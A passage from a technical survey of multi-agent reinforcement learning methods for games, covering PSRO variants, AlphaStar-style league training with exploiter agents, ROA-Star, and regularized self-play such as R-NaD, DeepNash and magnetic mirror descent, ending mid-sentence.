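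If both players start with the first strategy, their exploitability is 1. Double oracle adds the second strategy and always plays it, because it beats the first. The third strategy then wins 2 per game, so exploitability doubles. (The paper sums both players' losses instead of averaging them, so its figures are twice as large.) In a version with nine strategies, exploitability rose in every iteration except the last.

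This problem arises because the restricted game limits the opponent, too, to the policies found so far. Anytime double oracle lets the opponent use any policy in the full game. It chooses the mixture of a player's population that loses least to such an opponent, and that loss is the population exploitability. In the example, the best mixture plays the first strategy two-thirds of the time and the second one-third. A best response wins only ⅔ per game, with either the second strategy or the third.

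Exploitability can then never rise as the population grows, because the new member can always be given zero probability. In rock-paper-scissors, exploitability is 1 with rock alone, ⅓ once paper is added, and 0 with all three. The least exploitable mixture of rock and paper is ⅓ rock and ⅔ paper.

Finding this mixture exactly is impractical in large games. Anytime PSRO approximates it by continually training a reinforcement learning opponent against the current mixture while a regret-minimizing rule adjusts the mixture against that opponent. With exact best responses, exploitability can rise only by a small amount that depends on how well the mixture has converged. This guarantee does not hold when the opponent is learned, but in 13-card Goofspiel, anytime PSRO had lower approximate exploitability than PSRO, and its exploitability curve was slightly smoother.

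This makes it safer to stop early, but it doesn't ensure a good final policy. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that in Leduc hold'em with learned best responses, both PSRO and anytime PSRO finished far more exploitable than CFR would. Anytime double oracle can also get stuck if several responses are equally good and the learner keeps returning one already in the population.

Neither algorithm reduces the number of pure policies that an equilibrium may need. *Toward Optimal Policy Population Growth in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with self-play PSRO, which adds a randomized policy along with each best response. To produce the randomized policy, it trains a new policy against the opponent's evolving best response and averages the new policy over the iteration. If that average were an equilibrium, one addition would be enough. In practice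 the average is a rough approximation, but adding it reduced exploitability much faster in the paper's test games, often within a few iterations. This gives PSRO some of the benefit of NFSP's averaging while keeping the population.

### The cost of each iteration

Every iteration of PSRO requires a complete reinforcement learning run for each player, and then more games to extend the payoff table. With more than two players, extending the table can take far more games than the training. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four players, ten policies each and 1,000 games per combination. Adding a tenth policy for each player creates 10⁴ − 9⁴ = 3,439 new combinations, which require about 3.4 million games, whereas training a best response usually takes around 10,000 games. With two players, the same formula gives only 19,000 games for the tenth policies,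 but 199,000 for the hundredth.

Their method reuses results from training to fill in a rough payoff table. It also limits the population, to about 30 policies in their games. When the population is full, the method solves the rough table for an equilibrium, sets aside the policies that equilibrium uses, and repeats with the rest. It then discards the least-used policy from the last group. Standard PSRO took 1.8 times as long as their method in two-player Goofspiel, 2.6 times as long in Leduc hold'em and 6.2 times as long in three-player Goofspiel. In the two-player games, their method was also less exploitable than PSRO.

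The savings are useful, but the table is inaccurate because the new policy is still changing while the method records its results. These inaccuracies matter most when the table determines the final mixture. The best population size may differ in larger games, and discarding old policies could bring back the forgetting that populations are supposed to prevent.

PSRO normally runs a separate set of games to train each player's new policy. In *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026) instead record one set of games, in which all players follow their current policy mixtures, and train all the new policies on it. With two players, this halves the number of training games.

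The simplest version worked in Kuhn poker but stalled at a higher exploitability than PSRO in Leduc hold'em. A good response often leads to situations that the current mixtures rarely reach, so the data contain little about them. To remedy this, each player follows its partly trained response some of the time while collecting data. When players did so with probability ½, the method came close to PSRO's exploitability with half the training games. Using ordinary PSRO training in every tenth iteration closed most of the remaining gap and needed about 55% as many training games as PSRO.

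Bighashdel and colleagues prove that mixing in other behaviour with probability δ leaves an equilibrium error of at most ε + 2Rδ, where ε is the error of the learned responses and R is the range of possible payoffs. The setting that worked best was δ = ½, where this bound is at least R. No player could gain more than R anyway, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that setting. The evidence for it is therefore empirical, and each result is an average over only three training runs.

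### Pursuit and evasion between quadrotors

*Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues, 2026) applied a simplified PSRO to real quadrotors, small four-rotor drones. One drone tries to catch an equally capable one in an arena of 3.6 by 4.8 metres, about 2 metres high. In simulation, the pursuer has 10 seconds to get within 10 centimetres of the evader. A drone that leaves the arena loses.

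Both controllers trained for 13 generations with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Each generation trained against frozen opponents from earlier generations and a few hand-designed controllers. Training used no payoff table or solver. One version sampled all these opponents equally, as in fictitious play, and another gave extra weight to difficult ones. The baseline trained each controller only against the latest opponent.

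Sánchez Roncero and colleagues then matched the final controllers against those from the other two methods. Their "balanced" score is the lower of a method's win rates as pursuer and as evader, so a method can't score well by mastering just one role.

| Training opponents | Balanced score | Balanced score from varied starting positions |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier policies, with extra weight on difficult ones | 0.59 | 0.44 |
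| Earlier policies, equally weighted | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Latest policy only | 0.27 | 0.15 |

The baseline's later pursuers were also worse at catching early evaders, which suggests that they had forgotten some of their skills.

The controllers then flew on two real drones weighing about 40 grams each, with no further training. Flights lasted 12 seconds, and the capture distance was 15 centimetres because the propeller guards could touch before the drones' centres got any closer. As pursuer, the best-scoring controller caught its opponent in 27 of 31 flights, including 10 of 13 against learned evaders. Its top speed was 4.87 metres per second. In its worst matchup, against the evader that had trained on equally weighted opponents, it made only two captures in five flights and flew out of the arena in two of the others. As evader, it escaped in 8 of 11 flights against other pursuers.

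This is good evidence that population training can produce controllers that work outside simulation and handle opponents from other training runs, but much weaker evidence that they are hard to exploit. The scores are win rates against a handful of existing opponents, and the study did not train new opponents to beat the finished controllers.

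## League training with exploiter agents

PSRO trains each new policy to win as much as possible against a mixture of earlier ones. League training instead runs many learning agents at once and gives them different goals. Main agents learn to beat all opponents, while exploiters learn to beat particular ones. The best-known league produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II.

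### The case for exploiters

DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to practice partners. A StarCraft player who wants to improve may ask a friend to play one particular strategy against them. The friend is trying to expose a flaw, not to beat every opponent.

DeepMind found that fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against all its past versions, did not produce strong StarCraft agents. Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so during reinforcement learning the agent concentrates on the easier ones and abandons the rest. An abandoned strategy stays weak even if more practice would make it good enough to beat the current agent, so the agent never learns to defend against it.

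Training for a high average win rate also discards strategies that work well against only a few opponents. Suppose a strategy wins 90% of games against the main agent but only 20% against each of 99 other players. Its average win rate is about 21%, so training for a high average would not favor it. An exploiter that plays only the main agent would win 90% of its games with the same strategy.

### AlphaStar's league

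In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, construct buildings and command armies in real time, and each sees only what is near their own units. A game involves thousands of decisions, with about 10²⁶ options for each. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have different units.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a league of 12 learning agents: three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters, divided equally among the game's three races. All 12 began as copies of supervised agents, which had learned to imitate human games. They trained for 44 days. Frozen copies of them, called players, were saved regularly, and the league eventually contained almost 900 players.

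| Role | Opponents | When it saves a copy | When it resets to the supervised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents; 50% all frozen players; 15% old main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 × 10⁹ steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with their frozen copies as easier practice | When it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 × 10⁹ steps | After every copy |
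| League exploiter | All frozen players | When it beats every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 × 10⁹ steps | After a copy, with probability 25% |

At AlphaStar's speed of 50,000 steps per second, 2 × 10⁹ steps take about 11 hours. If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to face, the 15% of its matches reserved for them become self-play.

The resets make exploiters start a new search for strategies instead of refining the last one they found. The resulting strategies may be easy to beat, but that doesn't matter because only the main agents play outside the league. Main agents never reset, so they can accumulate defences. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, whereas a main exploiter only has to beat the main agents.

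### Prioritized fictitious self-play

As the league grows, most frozen players become too weak to teach a main agent anything. AlphaStar therefore chooses opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). If x(B) is the learner's probability of beating player B, the learner meets B with probability

f(x(B)) / Σ f(x(C))

where the sum runs over all candidate opponents C. The default weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours opponents that beat the learner. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the same strength. The table shows how often a learner would meet three opponents, using p = 2.

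| Weighting | Opponent it beats 90% of the time | Opponent it beats 50% of the time | Opponent it beats 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 23% | 76% |
| x(1 − x) | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The weights in the second row are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, which sum to 1.07. A higher p gives the hardest opponent a larger share of the games, and p = 0 gives uniform sampling. DI-engine's *starcraft player*, open-source code for a similar league, uses p = 2 against past main exploiters.

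Uniform sampling trains an agent to maximise its average win rate, which a rare exploit barely affects. Suppose a main agent beats 99 players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. Learning to beat the exploiter 90% of the time would raise the average by 0.8 percentage points. If the new defence lowered the agent's win rate against each of the other players by one point, the average would fall. With p = 2, the agent plays 77% of its games against the exploiter, so the gain from fixing the weakness far outweighs the loss against the other players.

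A short calculation shows why this approximates worst-case training. Weighting opponents by (1 − x)^p pushes the policy in the direction that reduces

Σ (1 − x(B))^(p+1)

because the derivative of each term is proportional to (1 − x(B))^p times the change in x(B). Here 1 − x(B) is how often the learner fails to beat B. With p = 0, the learner reduces its average failure rate. With p = 2, it reduces the sum of the cubes, and the exploiter accounts for 98% of that sum in the example. As p grows, only the worst opponent matters. This is still the worst case within the league, so the league has to contain the right exploiters.

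The default weighting can cause disengagement, because it assigns most games to opponents that the learner never beats. The alternative weighting gives such opponents no games. It equals the formula that Cartlidge and Bullock used to reward parasites at λ = 0.5, up to a constant factor. AlphaStar uses the alternative weighting for main exploiters, which often start far behind the main agents, and for struggling main agents.

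### How much exploiters and matchmaking help

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in a simplified setup, with one map, only Protoss-against-Protoss games, and 10¹⁰ training steps, about 5% of the full run. Unless stated otherwise, the league contained only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and PFSP. The ratings use a scale on which a bot that never acts scores 0 and StarCraft's built-in "elite" bot scores 603.

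| League | Rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The full league's lead of 284 points over the first corresponds to a 67% win rate under the paper's rating formula, or 76% under the approximation it gives. Some of the lead may come from the choice of test opponents. They included 20 early league exploiters from AlphaStar's full league, and a main agent that had trained against league exploiters was probably better prepared for them.

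Relative population performance compares whole leagues. Every player in league A plays every player in league B, and an equilibrium solver computes each league's best mixture of players. The score is how often A's mixture beats B's, so 50% means the leagues are equally strong.

This score, which Vinyals and colleagues describe as a measure of exploitability, measures it only relative to the other league. Suppose league A contains rock and paper, league B contains rock and scissors, and a tie counts as half a win. At equilibrium, both leagues play rock two-thirds of the time, and A scores 67%. Yet the two leagues have equal population exploitability, because the best mixture in either one loses ⅓ per game to an opponent free to choose any move. The rise from 6% to 62% is good evidence that exploiters make a league stronger, but weaker evidence that they make it harder for a new opponent to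 exploit.

The matchmaking tests also measured forgetting. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

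Self-play produced a much stronger agent than either method that used only past versions, but the agent usually lost to at least one of its earlier versions. Mixing in PFSP removed this weakness without lowering the agent's rating. PFSP led to a clearly higher rating than uniform sampling, but the difference in forgetting was negligible. These leagues had no exploiters, though, so they lacked the rare counters that PFSP should handle best.

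The full league contained about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles with at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone, counting only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The exploiters were exploring strategies that very often beat one another in cycles, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

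### Human data

Exploiters cannot find a weakness if they never discover the strategy that exposes it. An agent that fights well with ground units will do worse at first if it builds aircraft, and random exploration will almost never produce the thousands of coordinated steps needed to use them well. AlphaStar got its variety of strategies from people, in three ways:

- The supervised agents learned from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%.
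- During reinforcement learning, every agent paid a penalty for choosing actions with different probabilities from the supervised agent.
- Main agents sometimes received a reward for following a strategy from a human game, described by its first 20 buildings and units and by what the player built overall.

In the simplified setup, an agent trained without human data reached a rating of 149, below the built-in "very easy" bot at 418. Imitation alone reached 936. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the rating only to 1,020, but adding the penalty raised it to 1,400, and adding the human strategies raised it further to 1,540. Together, these gains are much larger than the 284 points from exploiters.

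Human data also limits which weaknesses a league can find. The exploiters repeatedly restart from human-like play and are penalized for moving away from it, so they are likely to miss weaknesses that only very unusual play would reveal.

### Do exploiters stop working late in training?

During AlphaStar's full run, the main exploiters' performance declined, while the main agents improved against 17 test strategies from outside the league. Vinyals and colleagues interpret both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. But the exploiters' decline could also mean they had become too weak to find the remaining weaknesses.

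Two later teams favour that explanation. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, note that AlphaStar's main exploiters rarely caught up with its main agents as training went on, and argue that the computing power would have been better used elsewhere. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, reimplemented the league and found that its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent or the league. They suggest that an exploiter that starts from the supervised agent and searches freely has a harder task as its opponents improve.

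Huang and colleagues note that strong human players easily beat AlphaStar with the "cannon rush", an early attack using defensive turrets. The cannon rush was one of the 17 strategies in AlphaStar's own tests, so good results against a scripted version evidently did not guarantee a defence against people who used it well.

### ROA-Star's directed exploiters

Huang and colleagues' system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a specific build order to follow, chosen from 193 human strategies. An exploiter keeps the same one until its next reset. At each reset, it becomes one of three types:

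| Type | Chance | Starting point | Build order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitative | 30% | Current main agent | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most |
| Explorative | 50% | Supervised agent | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately |
| Unconditioned | 20% | Supervised agent | None, as in AlphaStar |

Exploitative exploiters refine strategies that already work, which can reveal mistakes in controlling individual units. Explorative exploiters develop strategies that the main agent has neglected. An agent can easily game AlphaStar's usual reward for resembling a build order by building the common units and skipping the crucial ones. ROA-Star instead rewards each correct item only until the first mistake, and adds a training signal that pushes the agent towards the item it missed. In tests on six neglected build orders, exploiters with the old reward never completed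 the final item. With the new method, they built it in 50% to 80% of the games in which they had completed everything before it.

ROA-Star also trains a network to predict the opponent's hidden buildings and units, and rewards agents for scouting that improves the prediction.

After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested the main agents from ROA-Star and their AlphaStar reimplementation against every model in both leagues, with 100 games per pair:

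| Measure | AlphaStar reimplementation | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Worst win rate against any model | 1% | 44% |
| Average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Relative population performance | 22% | 78% |

The gap in worst-case win rate is very large, but it doesn't show that the original AlphaStar was as easy to exploit as the baseline. The baseline used the same hardware as ROA-Star, and its main agent trained for about 9.5 × 10⁹ steps, 5% of the original's total. Each agent had also trained against the models from its own league, so ROA-Star's agent had practised against the exploiters that the baseline's agent faced for the first time.

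Opponent prediction also made ROA-Star harder to exploit. In a five-day test against the main agents from other versions of the system, the worst-case win rate was 6% for the baseline, 21% with the new exploiters, and 50% with both the new exploiters and opponent prediction. An agent may need to predict an attack before it can use the defence it learned from an exploiter. Professional players who played several games against the final ROA-Star agent won more often as they learned its habits, but none won most of their games.

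### Cheaper leagues

AlphaStar's league is far too expensive for most researchers. The table lists the hardware used to train each full league. TStarBot-X and ROA-Star each learned to play only one of StarCraft's three races.

| System | Learning agents | Processors | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaStar | 12 | 3,072 TPU cores, 50,400 CPU cores | 44 days |
| TStarBot-X | 9 | 144 GPUs, 13,440 CPU cores | 57 days |
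| ROA-Star | 4 | 256 GPUs, 18,400 CPU cores | 50 days |
| Minimax Exploiter | 2 | 2 GPUs and one machine running games | About 4 days |

AlphaStar's league design failed when Han and colleagues copied it with a small fraction of the computing power. The main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. Training exploiters for as many steps as in AlphaStar would have taken more than ten days between resets. With fewer steps, the exploiters were too weak to catch up with the main agent, which never resets, and the problem got worse over time.

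TStarBot-X addresses this by letting exploiters keep more of what they have learned. Some start from one of six networks, each trained on human games that feature a particular unit or strategy. Others can resume from a past exploiter that beats the main agent in 20% to 50% of games, with preference for the one closest to 50%. Always resuming from the best past exploiter was less stable, because it could quickly fill the league with strong exploiters that used similar strategies.

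In one-week tests, the new exploiters made the main agent clearly stronger but the league as a whole only slightly stronger. The final system also used hand-written rules for a few decisions, such as which buildings to construct after seeing enemy aircraft. It won 35 of 36 games against four highly ranked players.

Another way to save computation is to give exploiters more feedback. An exploiter normally learns only whether it won, but its opponent is frozen, so the system can also read the opponent's own estimate of how well it is doing. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use the reward

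R − αγ × max over a of Q(s′, a)

where R is the ordinary reward, s′ is the next position and Q(s′, a) is the main agent's estimate of its future winnings if it takes action a. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, and α is a small weight. The exploiter thus gets immediate credit for reaching positions that the main agent considers bad. The second term disappears when the game ends, and the researchers shift it so that it is never positive, to stop an exploiter from collecting rewards by prolonging the game.

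The main agent's estimates are likely to be wrong where it has an unknown weakness. If it rates a losing position as winning, the extra reward steers the exploiter away from that position. A small α limits this effect. In Connect 4, an agent that relied entirely on its opponent's imperfect evaluation failed to learn, while one that gave that evaluation a weight of 0.01 learned much faster than a standard agent.

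Bairamian and colleagues then trained a small league on For Honor, a commercial sword-fighting game, without human data. In 100 hours, their method produced 16 exploiters that beat the current main agent at least 85% of the time, compared with 13 for standard exploiters. They also compared the main agents from the best run with each of four exploiter types. The agent trained with their exploiters won 80% of duels against the one trained with standard exploiters, and at least 66% against each of the other two. These results are encouraging for so little compute, but they are only head-to-head win rates.

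### Leagues in 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems use a pool of frozen opponents, as AlphaStar did, but no dedicated exploiters. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), racing agents draw 75% of their opponents from their own past versions and the rest from 20 fixed policies. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits training equally between the latest opponent and past ones chosen by PFSP. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* trains partly against a fixed-size league, which a new version can join only if it is rated higher than the weakest member. This rule keeps the league strong, but it would exclude an exploiter that beats the current agent and loses to all other agents.

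*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses exploiters in a small league for the bluffing card game Coup. Every 50,000 games, the system saves a copy of the main agent, trains an exploiter against the current league for another 50,000 games, and adds the exploiter to the league. All agents start from random play, so human data is not always necessary in simpler games.

*Learning to Contest* (2026) tests more directly whether learned exploiters help. Its agents share a resource and can contest a free-rider's claims, but contesting wastes some of the resource. The paper's measure of exploitability, which differs from the one for zero-sum games, is 6 for an unprotected group. It fell to 1.90–2.24 when agents trained against a fixed opponent that always claims the resource, and to 1.20–1.51 when they trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters. Agents trained against the fixed opponent did not learn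 when contesting was worthwhile.

League training with exploiters can still leave an agent with large weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on the fighting game Street Fighter in which researchers froze each trained agent and used PPO to train a new opponent against it. League training and PSRO improved robustness, but the new opponents still won more than half their games against the agents from every method. The opponent trained against the league's agent won about 94% of its games.

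## Regularized self-play without a population

PSRO and league training deal with cycling by giving the learner more opponents. Another approach trains a single agent only against itself and changes how it learns. Its proponents argue that self-play fails because the learning dynamics circle the equilibrium, so damping this cycling should be enough. Researchers have used this approach to train superhuman agents for two large games with hidden information, the board game Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io.

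### Why the last iterate matters

Regret minimization and fictitious play guarantee only that the average policy approaches equilibrium. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. If the last iterate converges, the agent can simply play its final policy.

Averages also adapt slowly when the game changes, because they still include outdated policies. *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks* (Zhang and Stella, 2026) gives this as a second reason to want last-iterate convergence.

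### From an orbit to a spiral

Matching pennies shows how damping works. As before, x and y run from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and the equilibrium is x = y = 0. Without damping, the players circle it forever. Now suppose each player also pays a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance between its policy and a reference policy. If the reference is a fair coin flip, the dynamics become

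dx/dt = y − αx and dy/dt = −x − αy

The squared distance from equilibrium, x² + y², now changes at the rate −2α(x² + y²), so the players spiral inwards.

With discrete steps, the penalty has to be strong enough for the step size. If both players update at once with step size η, each step multiplies the squared distance by (1 − ηα)² + η². This is less than 1 only if

η < 2α/(1 + α²)

With α = 0.1, the players spiral inwards if η is below about 0.2 and outwards if it is higher. A weaker penalty therefore requires smaller steps.

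In most games, nobody knows the equilibrium in advance, so the reference will be somewhere else. If the reference is at distance d from the equilibrium, the players spiral into a point at distance αd/√(1 + α²) from it, which is about a fifth of d when α = 0.2. Weakening the penalty can reduce this remaining error, and so can restarting with that point as the new reference. In this game, every restart cuts the distance by the same factor.

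### Regularized Nash Dynamics

Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) moves the reference. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it in three steps:

1. **Transform the reward.** Replace a player's reward r with r − α log(π(a)/ρ(a)) + α log(π′(a′)/ρ′(a′)). Here a, π and ρ are the player's action, policy and reference policy, and a′, π′ and ρ′ are the opponent's. A player pays for choosing an action more often than its reference does. The opponent receives that payment, which keeps the game zero-sum.
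2. **Run the dynamics.** Let both players learn by replicator dynamics in the transformed game until they reach its fixed point.
3. **Update the reference.** Make the fixed point the new reference and return to step 1.

The second step always converges because a Lyapunov function, which measures the distance to the fixed point, keeps decreasing. The players therefore cannot cycle, since that would return them to an earlier distance. The fixed point is not yet an equilibrium of the original game, but the sequence of fixed points provably converges to one.

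Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies, using α = 0.2 and a reference policy in which both players show heads 99.9% of the time. The first fixed point in the table is theirs, and the other two come from solving the same equations again.

| Policies | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reference | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| First fixed point | 0.896 | 0.263 | 0.63 |
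| Second fixed point | 0.472 | 0.386 | 0.14 |
| Third fixed point | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.02 |

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it fights. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 private hands in Texas hold'em, so a program can't track the probability of each arrangement as DeepStack does for hands in poker.

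DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, learned using only R-NaD, without search or data from human games. A neural network represents its policy, and each round lasts a fixed number of training steps, so the policy only approximately reaches that round's fixed point. Training also shifts gradually from one reference policy to the next. The convergence proof applies only to the exact version of R-NaD, without these approximations.

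The network gives every legal move a probability above zero, so it occasionally made obvious mistakes. Perolat and colleagues reduced these by setting low probabilities to zero late in training and filtering out remaining mistakes during play.

DeepNash won over 97% of its games against earlier Stratego programs. In April 2022, it won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which put it third in both the 2022 and all-time rankings. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that its opponents were far below the top human level, because most players had left Gravon by then. The Gravon result is decent evidence of skill but poor evidence of robustness, because the opponents didn't know they were playing a program with a fixed strategy and so had no reason to search for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly.

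Ataraxos, from Sokota and Vinitsky's team, has since surpassed DeepNash. It beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Ataraxos builds on a simpler update rule than R-NaD.

### Magnetic mirror descent

That rule is magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*. At each step, the new policy is the π that maximizes

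Σ π(a) q(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, π_old)

KL(π, ρ) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/ρ(a)) measures how far π is from ρ and is zero when they are equal. The three terms have different jobs:

- The first favours actions with a high expected payoff q(a) against the opponent's current policy.
- The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference ρ, called the magnet, which is often uniform random play. The strength of the pull, α, is called the temperature.
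- The third keeps the new policy close to the current one, π_old. A larger step size η allows bigger changes.

The maximization has an exact solution:

π_new(a) ∝ [π_old(a) × ρ(a)^(αη) × e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη))

This costs no more to compute than ordinary mirror descent, which is the special case α = 0 and can cycle or diverge.

The policies stop changing when π(a) is proportional to ρ(a)e^(q(a)/α) for both players. With a uniform magnet, this is a quantal response equilibrium, a concept from economics for players who sometimes make mistakes but make serious ones less often. At a high temperature, the players choose almost at random. As the temperature approaches zero, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium.

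In sequential games, the convergence proof applies to a version that updates a player's whole strategy at once. Reinforcement learning applies the update rule separately at each information state. Sokota, D'Orazio and their colleagues have not proved that this version converges, but it did in their tests on small games, where it was competitive with counterfactual regret minimization.

### What the penalty costs

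The game that adds a dud move to rock-paper-scissors shows the cost of a fixed penalty. The dud loses to the other three moves, so a Nash equilibrium never uses it. A quantal response equilibrium plays it e^(−1/α) times as often as rock. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even against the other three moves and beats the dud, so the policy's exploitability is exactly how often it plays the dud:

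| Temperature α | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 |

A lower temperature α therefore gives a better final result, but it slows learning. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the convergence theorem requires a step size η no larger than α. Each step then divides the KL distance to the quantal response equilibrium by at least 1 + ηα. With the largest permitted step, the distance is guaranteed to halve every 70 steps when α = 0.1 and every 6,900 steps when α = 0.01, so dividing the temperature by ten multiplies the guaranteed time by about a hundred.

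One compromise is to start with a strong penalty and gradually weaken it. This works well in practice, but Holeček and Lisý know of no convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with a shrinking penalty or a moving magnet. R-NaD has a convergence proof because it moves the reference only after the players have reached a fixed point. Neither method guarantees low exploitability when used with neural networks.

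A related method perturbs the learning dynamics directly. Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, add "mutation" to replicator dynamics, which moves some probability towards a reference policy at a rate μ:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) [q(a) − v] + μ [ρ(a) − π(a)]

Here v is the policy's average payoff. In a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, players following replicator dynamics circled the equilibrium. With a little mutation, they spiralled in to a point very close to it, and with μ = 1 they settled noticeably further away. Abe and colleagues prove that exploitability, averaged over the seats, falls exponentially fast to at most μ. Their algorithm periodically copies the current policy into the reference to remove the remaining error, much as R-NaD does.

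### Convergence without a penalty

Optimistic methods damp the cycles by having each player treat the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones and respond to that forecast. In matching pennies, a player therefore starts to change direction before the opponent has finished moving. Fiegel and colleagues note that with exact payoffs, the last iterate of optimistic mirror descent converges exponentially fast, but at a rate that depends on the game. The forecasts are less useful when payoffs are noisy, as they always are when an agent learns from sampled games.

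Zhang and Stella revive an older alternative, the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamics. Let g(a) be how much more action a earns than the current policy does on average, or zero if it earns less. Then

dπ(a)/dt = g(a) − π(a) Σ g(b)

where the sum runs over all actions b. Probability flows towards every action that beats the average, including actions the player has never used, whereas replicator dynamics can't revive an action whose probability is zero. If no action beats the average for either player, nothing changes and the policies are an equilibrium. These dynamics converge in zero-sum games without a penalty or a reference policy, which leaves fewer settings to tune.

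They have trouble with noise, however. Because g ignores negative values, random errors in the payoffs don't cancel out, and an average action looks better than average about half the time. Zhang and Stella prove that the dynamics settle within a neighbourhood of equilibrium whose size depends on the noise. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with continuously changing payoffs, their method stayed close to the moving equilibrium while regularized replicator dynamics swung widely. Regularized replicator dynamics have this weakness because they depend on an old reference policy, but it matters less in games with fixed rules.

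### Learning from sampled payoffs

Many convergence results assume that players know what every action would have earned. Under bandit feedback, a player sees only the payoff of the action it took. The average policy can still approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2), where t is the number of rounds. The last iterate converges more slowly if the players can't see each other's actions. According to Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, its best possible rates in that case are t^(−1/3) in expectation and t^(−1/4) with high probability.

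Fiegel and colleagues explain the difference with a game in which player 2's equilibrium policy makes both of player 1's actions equally good. To find its own equilibrium policy, player 1 has to detect a small payoff difference ε, which is visible only when player 2 deviates from equilibrium. If player 2 deviates by δ, one round provides information proportional to (δε)².

Suppose both players' errors have to shrink like t^(−a). After T rounds, player 1 has information proportional to ε²T^(1−2a), enough to detect differences down to about T^(−(1−2a)/2). Its own error can therefore shrink at the required rate only if a ≤ (1 − 2a)/2, which means a ≤ ¼. The closer player 2 gets to equilibrium, the less player 1 can learn. (The faster rate in expectation is possible because the players can occasionally spend a whole round exploring.)

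Hait and colleagues prove that seeing the opponent's actions restores the t^(−1/2) rate for the last iterate, with high probability. Self-play can meet this condition because one program chooses both players' actions. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 then takes 10,000 rounds instead of 100 million. Their algorithm changes its policy only about log t times, each time by solving an estimate of the game with a penalty that keeps every action's probability above zero.

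*Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^{-1/4}) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a convergence rate of about t^(−1/4) when players choose from a continuous range of strategies without seeing the opponent's choice. Such bounds grow with the number of actions or dimensions, so they are of little use for estimating how long an agent must train in a game like Stratego.

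### How Ataraxos trains

Ataraxos uses one network to arrange its pieces and another to move them. Both learn from self-play with a policy gradient method that includes the two penalties of magnetic mirror descent. For moves, the magnet is a policy that picks a movable piece uniformly at random and then one of its legal moves. The setup network instead gets a bonus for varied arrangements.

The main innovation is to weaken the penalty and shrink the updates together. In training iteration n, the move network uses

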